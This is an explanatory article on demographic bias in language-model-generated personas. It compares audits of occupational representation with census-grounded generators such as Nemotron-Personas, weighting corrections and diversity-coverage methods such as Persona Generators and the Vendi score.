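GPT-4's curve is S-shaped because the model generates too few women in jobs where women are a small minority and almost only women in jobs where they are a clear majority. Mistral-medium and DeepSeek have even steeper slopes, at 19.4 and 27.6. A shift from 60% women to 97% in a job is large, but the exaggeration for women looks slight on a second scale that Van der Linden and colleagues derive from the slopes, where all four models are 0.05 to 0.19 above parity.

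The curve describes a tendency across jobs, and individual jobs can lie far from it. Officially, 20% of software developers are women. Gemini's curve predicts 12% for a job with that share, but 85% of the software developers Gemini generated were women.

### Why the averages and the curves disagree

The audit reports each group's position in two ways, which don't always match. The first is the plain average of the differences across all occupations and models. The second is the shift at the median occupation, taken from the curve. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

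| Group | Average difference | Shift at the median, models pooled | Shift at the median, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | −44.3 to −17.7 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −11.1 to −10.6 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | −0.5 to +12.5 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | −4.1 to +12.6 |
| Women | slightly positive | −6.1 | −7.6 to +10.7 |

The result for Black workers is the most consistent. In the median occupation they make up about 11% of real workers, so a shift of −10.8 percentage points leaves almost none. The few who remain are mostly in a handful of jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output. The slope for Black workers is below parity because their share stays near zero across most of the range, so it doesn't show that the model weakens a stereotype, as a slope below parity normally would.

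The models overrepresented Asian workers on average, but three of the four underrepresented them in a typical job. At the median occupation, where the official Asian share is about 4%, GPT-4, Mistral-medium and DeepSeek all fell below that share, and only Gemini was above it. A few professions raised the average. For example, the Asian share was 87 percentage points higher among Mistral-medium's biologists than among real biologists, and 82 points higher among DeepSeek's librarians than among real librarians.

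The figures for women are the least reliable. Three of the models are 6.9 to 10.7 points above the official share at the median, but the pooled figure is −6.1. The results depend heavily on the type of regression. The headline figures come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations with unusual influence on the curve, and it puts Gemini 7.6 points below the official share. The appendix also reports an ordinary regression, whose intercept puts Gemini about 1 point above the official share. The ordinary regression also lowers Gemini's slope to 4.7, about what an accurate model would have, while the other three models' slopes remain steep at 9.6 to 11.5.

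The published p-values test whether the intercept differs from zero, the value at which the model makes 50% of workers women. They therefore don't test the relevant question, which is whether the model's share differs from 36%. Tested against 36% with the ordinary regression's standard errors, none of the four shifts for women is statistically significant at the 5% level. The shortfall of Black workers passes the same test in all four models. So there is good evidence that the models produce too few Black workers and that three of them exaggerate existing gender divisions, but little evidence that they add or remove women overall.

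### How the official figures count Hispanic workers

The White shortfall needs a different check because American labour statistics treat "Hispanic" as an ethnicity and "White" as a race, and count most Hispanic workers as both. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 19% of the labour force was Hispanic in 2023, and 89% of those people were also White. The models could give a persona several labels but did so less than 1% of the time. If a model reproduced the labour force perfectly but labelled each Hispanic worker only as Hispanic, its White share would therefore appear about 17 percentage points too low (0.19 × 0.89), even though no White workers were missing.

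The effect is about as large in the audit's own occupations. The regression figures imply a median Hispanic share of about 18%, which makes the loss from labelling about 16 points, roughly half the average White shortfall of 31 points. At the median, labelling could account for nearly all of DeepSeek's shortfall of 17.7 points, about two thirds of GPT-4's 23.7 and little more than a third of Gemini's 44.3.

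The effect of the single label also differs between jobs. Official figures show that 74% of housekeepers are White and 52% are Hispanic, so the single label would lower the White share by about 46 points. Only about 5% of biologists are Hispanic, so it would lower their White share by 5 points. Mistral-medium's White share for biologists fell short by 84 points, so most of that gap is a real shortage of White workers. Allowing for the overlap hardly changes the other racial results. Only 5% of Hispanic workers are also Black, which accounts for 1 point of the Black shortfall, and the overlap cannot explain why a model produces too many Hispanic or Asian workers.

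The same overlap accounts for what the audit calls a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity. Van der Linden and colleagues estimate the real share of "multi-race" workers by adding up the official shares of the four groups and subtracting 100. For cooks, that is 69.1 + 17.2 + 7.0 + 39.6 − 100, or about 33%, and the models produced practically none. But that 33% consists overwhelmingly of Hispanic cooks, who are also counted under a race. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts people who report two or more races in a separate category and leaves them out of the White, Black and Asian figures. That category is 2% of the labour force, so measured against it the models fall short by 1 or 2 points, compared with the 10 to 40 points the audit reports. The audit's range doesn't quite fit the official figures either, since the same sum gives 46 for housekeepers and 3 for software developers.

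According to an appendix to the audit, Hispanic workers make up most of the "multi-race" group, and the term should be read in that sense. The main text still refers to mixed-race erasure, and nothing in the paper corrects the White shortfall.

The main finding still holds. The audit's entropy figures probably slightly understate the gap between the models and a real workforce, because the overlap inflates the White share and so makes the real workforce seem less varied. With the national figures rescaled to add up to 1, the entropy of race is 1.41 when Hispanic workers are counted twice and 1.53 when they are counted once.

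### A different prompt produces a different typical person

Van der Linden and colleagues used a single prompt, so their audit can't show which results come from the models and which from the wording. Two other studies help because they used quite different prompts to generate people.

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models only a completed personality test, with no job or demographic details. The test has 24 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person tends to stay in the background on social occasions. The researchers used 826 sets of answers, which GPT-4o had produced in an earlier study while playing a mostly female group aged about 19. They asked five models, all from 2024 or earlier, to imagine the person behind each set of answers and state their age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location.

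The personas' answers to the personality test varied, but their demographics hardly did. Their average age was 28 to 32. Most lived in large American cities such as Chicago and San Francisco, with London the only exception, and worked in fields such as finance, technology, design and research. None was Muslim or Jewish. Black people made up less than 1% of every model's population. The gender split depended on the model. Meta's Llama 3.2-3B made all of them men, its larger Llama 3.1-70B made 78% men, GPT-3.5 made 91% women and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 88% women. GPT-4o was the most varied, with 45% men, 26% women and 29% non-binary people.

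Amidei and colleagues repeated the whole exercise ten times per model, and the percentages rarely moved by more than two or three points. The defaults are stable, so running the same prompt again doesn't correct them. The study has no official reference distribution, because nobody knows what mix of people should lie behind these answers, so it provides evidence of concentration but little evidence about accuracy.

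The researchers then changed the test answers to give every persona the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Llama 3.1-70B made 94% of the personas men. The change replaced one typical person with another instead of making the population more varied. Raising neuroticism moved the shares much less. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to gender identity or sexual orientation, and worry that the models treat such identities as a sign of disorder.

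In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models, each its company's leading one in August 2024, to describe a person identified by a name or a group, such as "Juan" or "a Hispanic man". Each model wrote a 200-word description and then a list of attributes, most of them with fixed options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95% of the people with men's names engineers. GPT-4o mini gave the job of software engineer to 92% of the people whom the prompt identified as Asian. It also described all 500 people with women's names and 499 of the 500 with men's names as politically liberal.

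Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-70B appear in both studies, which makes it possible to compare what the same models did with different prompts.

| | Amidei and colleagues: personality answers | Wang and colleagues: a man's or woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, politics | 91% centrist | over 90% liberal |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sexual orientation | 97% heterosexual | 89% of men homosexual, 69% of women bisexual |
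| Llama 3.1-70B, politics | 43% conservative, 37% progressive | over 90% liberal |
| Llama 3.1-70B, sexual orientation | almost 100% heterosexual | 80% of men homosexual, 81% of women bisexual |

The defaults are nearly opposite. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues listed the options "heterosexual/homosexual/bisexual" in the prompt, and they acknowledge that naming an option can make a model more likely to choose it. The studies also conflict on race. The job prompt produced too few White workers, while the personality prompt produced populations that were 89% to 100% White with every model except Claude. The two studies used different models, so the prompt may not be the only cause.

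In all three studies, the generated people cluster around a typical person. Who that person is depends heavily on the prompt's wording, which is a reason for caution about statements such as "language models underrepresent White workers" or "language models make everyone liberal". A developer who measures the defaults of one prompt learns little about those of another.

### Treating groups alike and still getting them wrong

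Wang and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of error, similar to the split between shift and exaggeration. They define stereotype bias as a difference between groups within the model's output. For gender, ethnicity and generation, they find the two groups whose distributions differ most, measure the gap on a scale where 0 means identical, and average the three results. Deviation bias is a difference between the model's output and the real population. They test every share against American survey data and count the statistically significant differences.

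The political views GPT-4o mini assigned to personas show why stereotyping and deviation need separate measures. When the prompt contained only a name, the stereotype score was 0.007 because the model made practically everyone liberal regardless of sex, ethnicity or age. The deviation score was 0.889 because almost every share was wrong. A check that only compared groups with each other would have missed this error. The pattern was reversed for religion when the prompt stated the group outright. The stereotype score was 0.687, partly because the model made 98% of Asian people Buddhist and all the White, Black and Hispanic people Christian, but the deviation score was only 0.292.

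The deviation score depends on how many texts the researchers collected. GPT-4o mini made 2% of people with men's names Buddhist, against a reference of about 1%, and with 500 texts this counts as a significant deviation. The percentages were the same for people with typically White names, but with only 50 texts the difference doesn't count. A larger sample would therefore raise the score even if the model didn't change. Total variation distance is less sensitive to sample size and also shows how large the error is. The researchers didn't calculate a deviation score for occupations because they considered the real distributions too hard to obtain, so there is no official figure to compare with the 92% of Asian people who were made software engineers.

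### Results for newer models

Most of these findings concern models from 2023 and 2024. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) tested 10,000 personas from each of twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. They measured how strongly name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation are associated with social class, education, occupation and interests, using Cramér's V rescaled so that 1 marks the threshold for a large effect.

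| Model | Average of all 16 pairs | Gender and occupation | Ethnicity and occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.37 |

The association between demographics and jobs weakened up to GPT-4o and then grew again. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-3.5, so newer models were not reliably better at keeping the two apart. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model, GPT-5 nano, had the lowest average, 0.71.

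A high score doesn't necessarily mean a generated workforce is inaccurate, though, because gender and ethnicity are associated with occupation in reality too. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Asian people are 7% of American workers but 36% of software developers. An accurate workforce would therefore score well above zero, and Cao and colleagues did not calculate that score. Their figures can rank the models by strength of association, but can't show which of them exaggerate it.

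Their prompt also differs from the others by asking for 20 "diverse" profiles at once, so the model is told to vary the profiles and can draw on the earlier ones when generating each new one. Generating a staff list for a new company is closer to this than to making thousands of separate requests. The profiles still showed strong links between ethnicity and occupation, which suggests that a model told to vary its people may do so in stereotyped ways, giving each kind of person the expected job. Drawing sex and ethnicity from official figures would correct the overall shares, but would not by itself correct how each group is distributed across jobs.

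## The case for taking demographics from official statistics

A language model asked repeatedly for a nurse may return much the same nurse every time. One remedy is statistics-based generation, in which a program draws each person's age, sex, home and job from official figures before the model writes anything. The mix of people then no longer depends on the wording of a prompt.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas datasets take their demographics from official statistics. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that the collection now has ten regional editions, for places with about 2.4 billion inhabitants. They also report that a language model without these statistics failed to reproduce even the age distribution of the United States, but they give no figures for that test.

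Taking demographics from official statistics should also reduce repetition. Meyer and Corneil argue in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* that a model asked for 10,000 customer queries with no other input will write variations on a handful of people. If every request comes with a different person, such as a 62-year-old retired electrician in Pittsburgh, the model has to vary what it writes.

### How Nemotron-Personas builds a person

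In the first of four stages, the program scores each persona on five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and extraversion. Scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the program converts each one into a label from "very low" to "very high" with a sentence of description. About 38% of personas are average on any given trait, and roughly 7% are at each extreme. In Meyer and Corneil's description, the curve is the same for every age, sex and job.

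Demographics come next, from a probabilistic graphical model. This is a statistical model, not a language model, and it records which attributes depend on which. Drawing every attribute separately could produce, in Meyer and Corneil's example, a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. The graphical model avoids this by making the probabilities for one attribute depend on the values of others. For two attributes, the rule is

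$$P(\text{job}, \text{sex}) = P(\text{job}) \times P(\text{sex} \mid \text{job})$$

For the payroll software firm described earlier, the program would make each employee a developer with probability 0.6 and each developer a woman with probability 0.2. The chance of drawing a female developer is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. For a female administrator, it is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A staff drawn this way would, on average, match the reference distribution.

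Each link of this kind requires a table that reports the attributes together. For the American edition, Greco and colleagues list selected joint distributions from Census Bureau tables, along with data on how common each name is. Where no table covers a combination, the builders have to make an assumption, and the simplest is that the attributes are unrelated.

A language model then receives the person's name, sex, age, occupation, location and personality descriptions, and writes a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. In a second request, the model turns these into short descriptions of the person at work, on holiday, as a patient and so on. The model is instructed to avoid stereotypes and to take age into account. It cannot change anyone's age or job, but no official figures constrain the hobbies and career goals it writes.

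Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPersona*, get their demographics more directly. For most populations, they draw whole rows from census microdata, which are anonymised records of individual people. Each row's combination of attributes occurred in a real person, so nobody has to reconstruct how the attributes are linked, but the row contains only the attributes that census collected. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) emphasises that using published totals has a privacy advantage, because none of the resulting records belongs to a real individual.

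### What NVIDIA discloses about the Korean edition

Outside researchers have examined the Korean edition, released in April 2026, more closely than any other. It contains one million invented adults aged 19 to 99. NVIDIA advertises seven million personas because each adult has seven short descriptions.

The dataset's documentation page, called the dataset card, names the language model (Google's Gemma 4 31B) and five sources. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, lists the sources as the national statistics service, the Supreme Court's name statistics, the national health insurer, a food consumption survey and private data from the internet company NAVER, which outsiders cannot check. The card also discloses that the dataset makes a large simplification by treating sex, income, education and field of study as independent influences on occupation.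 An engineering degree therefore changes the odds of an engineering job in the same way for women as for men. Bae found that the dataset closely matches official figures on age, sex and province but fails on some links involving occupation, education and military service.

The card does not identify the statistical tables, their dates or which people they cover. NVIDIA's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026), the launch announcement, gives only a range of release dates, 2020 to 2026. It also calls every persona "demographically accurate", although only a whole set of personas can be. Greco and colleagues are more careful, warning that sampling from chosen distributions does not guarantee a match with a real population, and that discarding faulty records afterwards can skew the mix by removing rare cases.

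### One million Koreans compared with the register

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, tested the match. They sorted the million records into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces. One cell, for example, holds women aged 70 and over in Seoul. They compared each cell's share of the records with its share of the 44 million adults on South Korea's resident register in April 2026.

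The total variation distance was 0.0181, or 1.81 percentage points. Most of it came from age group, which had a distance of 0.0159 on its own, compared with 0.0055 for province and 0.0005 for sex. The cell with the largest error, older women in Seoul, was 0.15 percentage points too small.

Song and Hong compare the dataset's 1.81-point error with two benchmarks. A population with the right totals for sex, age and province, but with the three unrelated to one another, would be 5.20 points from the register. A million records drawn at random from the register's own proportions would be 0.51 points away on average. The dataset's error lies between the two, so chance alone doesn't explain it.

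The distance is also a ceiling. For any group that someone can define by combining these cells, such as women aged 60 and over in the capital region, the share in the dataset differs from the share on the register by at most 1.81 points. Song and Hong convert this ceiling into an equivalent sample size, the size of a random survey whose margin of error would be just as large. At 95% confidence, the margin of error $m$ for a proportion $p$ in a random sample of $n$ people is

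$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when $p$ is 0.5, which makes $p(1-p)$ equal to 0.25. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 0.25\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2 = 0.25\left(\frac{1.96}{0.0181}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}930$$

Song and Hong round this to about 2,900, but that doesn't make the dataset worth 2,900 real respondents. If the personas in each cell answered questions exactly as real people in that cell do, the slightly wrong mix could shift the result of a yes-or-no question by at most 1.81 points. That shift would hardly matter if the personas replaced a poll of 1,000 people, whose margin of error is about 3.1 points, but it could matter if they replaced a survey of 10,000, whose margin is about 1 point. Drawing more personas would reduce random error but wouldn't correct the skewed mix.

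### Why the result changes with the reference

The 1.81 points are the distance from one month's register. Song and Hong repeated the comparison with 19 monthly registers and two censuses. The table gives some of the results, with sample sizes calculated from the formula above.

| Reference | Whom it counts | Distance, percentage points | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, April 2026 | Korean nationals, including those living abroad | 1.81 | 2,900 |
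| Register, January 2025 | Korean nationals, including those living abroad | 0.75 | 17,000 |
| Census, November 2024 | Korean nationals living in Korea | 0.56 | 30,000 |
| Census, November 2024 | Nationals and foreign residents living in Korea | 1.42 | 4,800 |
| Census, November 2025 | Korean nationals living in Korea | 1.39 | 5,000 |

The date of the official figures matters because South Korea is ageing quickly. People aged 70 and over made up 15.20% of registered adults in January 2025 and 16.30% in April 2026. Their share in the dataset is 15.17%, which closely matches the January figure, but anyone who checked only the April figures might conclude that the generator has trouble producing old people. The register's figures changed by 1.60 points between those two months, more than twice the dataset's distance from the January figures.

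The definition of the population matters about as much. The 2024 census counted 44.6 million adults, including 1.9 million foreign residents, whose distribution by age, sex and province differs from that of Korean nationals. The census figures with and without foreign residents are 1.31 points apart, so two official descriptions of South Korea's population can differ more from each other than the dataset differs from one of them.

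The best evidence for the method is the dataset's closest match, which is to the 2024 census of nationals. The dataset differs from that census by 0.56 points, and a million records drawn at random from the census would usually differ from it by 0.45 to 0.57. Song and Hong point out that this is the most favourable reference they tried and may not be the one NVIDIA used. The match also weakens when they count people by single years of age. Bae found too many 99-year-old men in every province, and no men at all at some ages between 90 and 97.

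South Korean election pollsters use the register, so a simulated election poll should use it too. None of these reference populations suits an invented company, because a workforce isn't a cross-section of adults, about a sixth of whom are 70 or over. Someone building a company would have to select working people in the right occupations. The quality of the employee personas would then depend on the links between occupation and other attributes, which Song and Hong did not test.

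### Correcting the proportions with weights

Users can make an outdated population match current official statistics without generating a new one, by weighting personas so that some count as more than one person and others as less. Pollsters routinely do this with real respondents. In cell weighting, all personas with the same combination of attributes get the same weight, which is that combination's share in the official statistics divided by its share in the generated population. This requires official figures for every combination. Raking, which needs only the totals for each attribute, adjusts the weights to match one attribute's totals, then the next, and repeats until all the totals match.

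Suppose a generator gives the payroll firm 50 developers and 50 administrators, with 30% women in both jobs. The firm should have 60 developers and 40 administrators, and 40 women overall. Raking first multiplies the developers by 1.2 and the administrators by 0.8. That leaves 30 women and 70 men, so it multiplies the women by 40/30 and the men by 60/70. Both sets of totals are now correct, so the process stops.

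| | Reference | Generated | After raking | After cell weighting | Cell weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women developers | 12 | 15 | 24 | 12 | 0.80 |
| Men developers | 48 | 35 | 36 | 48 | 1.37 |
| Women administrators | 28 | 15 | 16 | 28 | 1.87 |
| Men administrators | 12 | 35 | 24 | 12 | 0.34 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0 | |

Raking has turned this staff into firm B from the earlier example. It preserves any association between sex and job in the generated staff, but here there was none. Cell weighting adds the missing association from the official figures. Neither method could repair firm A, which had no female developers, because zero multiplied by any weight is zero.

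Weights are convenient for simulated surveys, where a program only has to average answers. But a company needs a whole number of employees, so an administrator with a weight of 1.87 can't be counted as 1.87 people. A builder would have to draw a new staff at random from the generated one, using the weights as odds.

In the Korean data, raking to the April 2026 totals cut the distance from 1.81 to 0.73 points. Raking worked much better there than in the payroll firm because the dataset already had most of the association between sex, age and province. It also made the choice of month less important. Across the 19 registers, the distance ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 points before raking and from 0.67 to 0.94 after.

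Cell weighting reduced the distance to zero, as it must when every cell has at least one record. The smallest of the 204 cells had 246. The weights were mild, between 0.87 and 1.24, so they barely reduced precision. With single years of age there are 2,754 cells, and 25 of them were empty, so weighting could not fully correct the distribution. Small samples would have the same problem, because 500 personas would average about 2.5 per cell across the 204 cells, and some cells would probably be empty.

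Weighting cannot correct differences between generated and real people within a demographic group, because everyone in the group gets the same weight. Suppose 60% of real female administrators want to work from home, but 90% of the generated ones say they do. Changing the group's weight changes its influence on the firm's average, but the figure for the group stays at 90%. The same limit applies to polls of real people. Song and Hong cite a 2014 simulation of Korean election polls in which Jang, Hong and Cho found that weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced systematic bias.

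### Right demographics and wrong answers

The strongest argument for official statistics is that they make errors in the make-up of a population visible and easy to fix. Song and Hong could measure the Korean dataset's error, trace much of it to the passage of time and remove it without NVIDIA's help. If a model makes every electrician a man, a user can reword the prompt, but that may not work, whereas if attributes are drawn from official statistics, the user can look up the share of women and change a number.

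Song and Hong call demographic alignment necessary but not sufficient for valid simulated answers. The 1.81-point ceiling applies to survey results only if the personas in each cell answer as real people do, and there is good evidence that they don't. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) told Claude 3.7 Sonnet one correct fact about a group, such as its sex or age range, and had it estimate how the group would answer. Across five surveys, the average total variation distance between the estimates and the group's real answers was 0.13 to 0.32. That is 7 to 18 times the Korean dataset's distance from the April register. The comparison is rough, since one distance is between answers and the other between demographics, but it suggests that most of the error in a simulated survey would come from the answers.

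Stating the demographic fact helped only a little. Compared with a prompt that gave no information about the group, it reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.04 in four surveys and increased it by 0.01 in the fifth. In the same study, Lee and colleagues had the model infer personas from film reviews, shopping histories and other surveys, but these personas rarely did better than the single demographic fact. The match improved substantially when they used people's true demographics to assign the personas to groups, which supports the claim that correct demographics are necessary.

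Accurate combinations of traits may be partly wasted on current models. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, gave eight models personas with one, two or three traits and compared their answers with those of real Americans in 15 Pew surveys. A model makes different errors when told that someone is Black than when told that someone is Republican. If it used both facts about a Black Republican, both sets of errors should appear together. In 75% to 82% of cases, the errors for one trait alone explained the answers better than the combined errors did.

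Because chance affects this test, Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated the results expected in two extreme cases. For GPT-4o mini, one trait would dominate about 40% of the time if the model combined both perfectly, and 84% if it always ignored one. The actual figure was 78%. Newer models did no better, at 79% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. In real groups, both traits had almost their full effect. A dataset can therefore contain the right number of Black Republicans while the model answers for most of them as if they had only one of those traits.

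Longer demographic profiles don't clearly solve the problem. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two models up to eight attributes of real American respondents and found no clear overall improvement over giving them none. Both models were small (4 and 13 billion parameters), so this is weaker evidence about leading models.

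Ye and colleagues think part of the problem is that even accurate data on age, sex and income explain little about many opinions. Their system searches more than 11,000 social science studies for attributes that predict the outcome in question, such as a tendency to reflect before answering, and draws those from statistical distributions as well. This worked well for belief in misinformation and attitudes to AI tools. Results were mixed for views on income redistribution, where simpler personas sometimes did better.

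## The case for covering the range of people instead of matching their frequencies

A population that matches official statistics contains few unusual people, because there are few in reality, which makes it harder to test how software treats them. Suppose 2% of a company's employees work at night because they look after a relative during the day, and a security tool wrongly flags their logins as an attack. A random staff of 25 has a 60% chance of including no such employee ($0.98^{25}$), and the test would then miss the problem. A tester would need about 150 random employees for a 95% chance of including at least one. A tester who instead picks 25 people with working hours as different as possible will include a night worker.

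Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this case in *Persona Generators*, which first appeared in February 2026. They distinguish density matching, which reproduces how common each kind of person is, from support coverage, which includes every possible kind of person, however rare. They aim for coverage, partly because a new product often has no users yet and so no proportions to match.

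### How Persona Generators works

The user supplies a short description of a situation, called the context, and a few diversity axes, which are the attitudes or traits that should vary. One context is set in 2035, when AI is automating nearly all office work. Its two axes are how threatening people find this and how much opportunity they see in it.

A program then prompts a language model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, in two stages. In the first, the model writes a brief description of each persona in turn, including the persona's position on each axis. This stage determines how varied the population is. In the second, the model expands each description into a full persona in a separate request. This stage mainly saves time, because the requests can run in parallel.

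To measure where the personas fall on each axis, Paglieri and colleagues give them questionnaires. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 of these, modeled on four established psychological tests. Their contexts range from software engineers with AI assistants in 2024 to merchants in Samarkand in the year 750. Gemma plays each persona and rates its agreement with about ten statements on a five-point scale. It rates each statement without seeing its previous answers, so they can't influence the next one. The average rating for each axis becomes a coordinate, so with two axes every persona is a point in a square.

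AlphaEvolve, a Google system, improves the program through an evolutionary search. It has a model rewrite the code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from three programs. In each of 500 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the code in response to an instruction, such as to request people at the extremes of each axis. The new program wrote 25 personas per questionnaire, and AlphaEvolve scored how widely their answers spread. Ten groups of programs evolved side by side, and roughly every 100 rounds, copies from the best groups replaced the worst. The researchers kept ten questionnaires out of the search to test the result.

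After the first of these replacements, every surviving program descended from the same starting design, in which code picks well-spaced positions on the axes and the model only describes someone who fits them. Statistics-based generation also takes the choice of people away from the model, but it bases that choice on census figures instead of spreading people evenly.

### Six measures of spread

The search uses six measures of how well the personas fill the space. The table shows five of them, first for four personas at the corners of a square whose axes run from 1 to 5, then with a fifth persona in the centre.

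| Measure | Meaning | Four personas | Five personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull volume | Area (or volume) inside a boundary stretched around the outermost personas | 16 | 16 |
| Coverage | Share of the space within a set distance of a persona, here 2 | 79% | 100% |
| Dispersion | Radius of the largest empty region; lower is better | 2.83 | 2 |
| Average pairwise distance | Typical distance between two personas | 4.55 | 3.86 |
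| Minimum pairwise distance | Distance between the two most similar personas | 4 | 2.83 |

The remaining measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the mismatch between the personas' distribution and an ideal, evenly spread one, so lower is better.

Improving one measure can worsen another. The fifth persona fills the hole in the middle but reduces both pairwise distances. A search that maximised only the hull could place a few people at the extremes and leave out everyone with moderate views, so Paglieri and colleagues use all six measures.

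They estimate coverage by scattering 10,000 random points over the space and counting those close enough to a persona. The cutoff is the distance at which an evenly spread population of the same size would cover at least 99% of the space, so a larger population has to meet a stricter standard.

None of the six measures involves real people. A perfect score would mean that every combination of attitudes is about equally common, which is unlikely in any real workforce.

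### Results against simpler methods

Paglieri and colleagues compared their best program with four baselines: a random sample from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, "Diversity Prompting", a generator that writes formative memories from childhood onwards, and personas with only a name. These are the results for 100 personas per context on the ten questionnaires kept out of the search.

| Method | Hull volume | Coverage | Dispersion (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Average distance |
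|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.68 | 59% | 2.15 | 26.8 | 3.07 |
| Diversity Prompting | 0.36 | 52% | 2.57 | 20.7 | 2.35 |
| Formative memories | 0.16 | 42% | 2.96 | 27.9 | 1.54 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.08 | 31% | 3.05 | 35.6 | 0.90 |
| Name only | 0.04 | 23% | 3.32 | 41.2 | 0.74 |

The evolved program reached the extremes far better than any baseline. Its hull volume with 25 personas was 0.36, as large as Diversity Prompting's with 100. Its advantage in coverage was much smaller, and Diversity Prompting came closer to an even spread. Diversity Prompting therefore provides much of the benefit without 500 rounds of search.

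The low score for Nemotron-Personas suggests that personas with varied demographics can still give similar answers when a model plays them, but the size of the gap is uncertain. *Simulating Diverse Human Cohorts*, a summary of the first version of the research, reports coverage with 25 personas as 82% for the evolved program, 76% for Nemotron-Personas and 46% for formative memories. The stricter standard for larger populations lowers coverage for every method, but it doesn't obviously explain why Nemotron-Personas fell from well above formative memories to below them. The main results also come from a single run of the search.

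A more basic problem with the questionnaires is that the same model writes the personas and answers for them, and some of the evolved personas include their own scores. One, a former electrician who lost his job to automation, describes his sense of threat as "sky-high at 0.91". A model playing him can choose answers that match that number. The questionnaires therefore show that the program can place personas at chosen points on the scales, but they are weaker evidence that the personas would behave differently in other situations.

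Two further tests measured behaviour. The baseline personas' jokes kept returning to a few subjects, such as skeletons and atoms, while the evolved personas' jokes were more varied. After a simulated car crash, baseline personas stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, but evolved personas sometimes had real arguments. These results were noisier, and programs that scored higher on the questionnaires didn't clearly do better here. The researchers also report that the evolved personas matched real people's answers on a personality test better than the baselines did.

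### The Vendi score

Someone with a staff list and biographies may have no axes along which to measure how varied the people are. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) propose a measure that needs only a similarity between each pair of items, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. The score is the effective number of different items, so a score of 5 means the set is as varied as five people with nothing in common.

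The similarities for $n$ personas form a matrix $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The score uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which add up to 1 and behave like the shares of separate groups:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If three personas are identical, every entry of $K$ is 1. The eigenvalues of $K/3$ are then 1, 0 and 0, which gives an entropy of 0 and a score of $e^0 = 1$. If all three are completely different, $K$ has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. All three eigenvalues are then $\tfrac13$, the entropy is $\ln 3$ and the score is 3. If two are identical and the third is completely different, the eigenvalues are $\tfrac23$, $\tfrac13$ and 0, and the score is 1.89.

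Rare people have little effect on this score. A staff with 90 copies of one persona and 10 of another scores only 1.38. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting called the order, which controls how much rare items count. The original score uses order 1. At order 0.1 the same staff scores 1.90, close to the full count of two, and at infinite order it scores 1.11. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for finding duplicates.

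The payroll firm from earlier shows the limits of the score. Suppose two employees have a similarity of 1 if they share both sex and job, and 0 otherwise. The reference workforce then scores 3.38. Firm A, where every developer is a man and every administrator a woman, scores only 1.96 because it has no female developers or male administrators. But firm B, which has the same share of women in both jobs, scores 3.84. It looks more diverse than the reference workforce because its employees are spread too evenly across the combinations of sex and job.

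Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) do this in *SynAE*, a framework for checking synthetic tests of software agents. They report diversity separately from fidelity and from validity (whether the recorded actions accomplish the task), and they found that no single measure was enough.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

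A much simpler way to get variety is to change the request. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for five responses and the probability of each, instead of one response. The prompt can also ask only for unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The idea is that a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical joke, but will most likely give a range of jokes if asked for a distribution. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internal probabilities.

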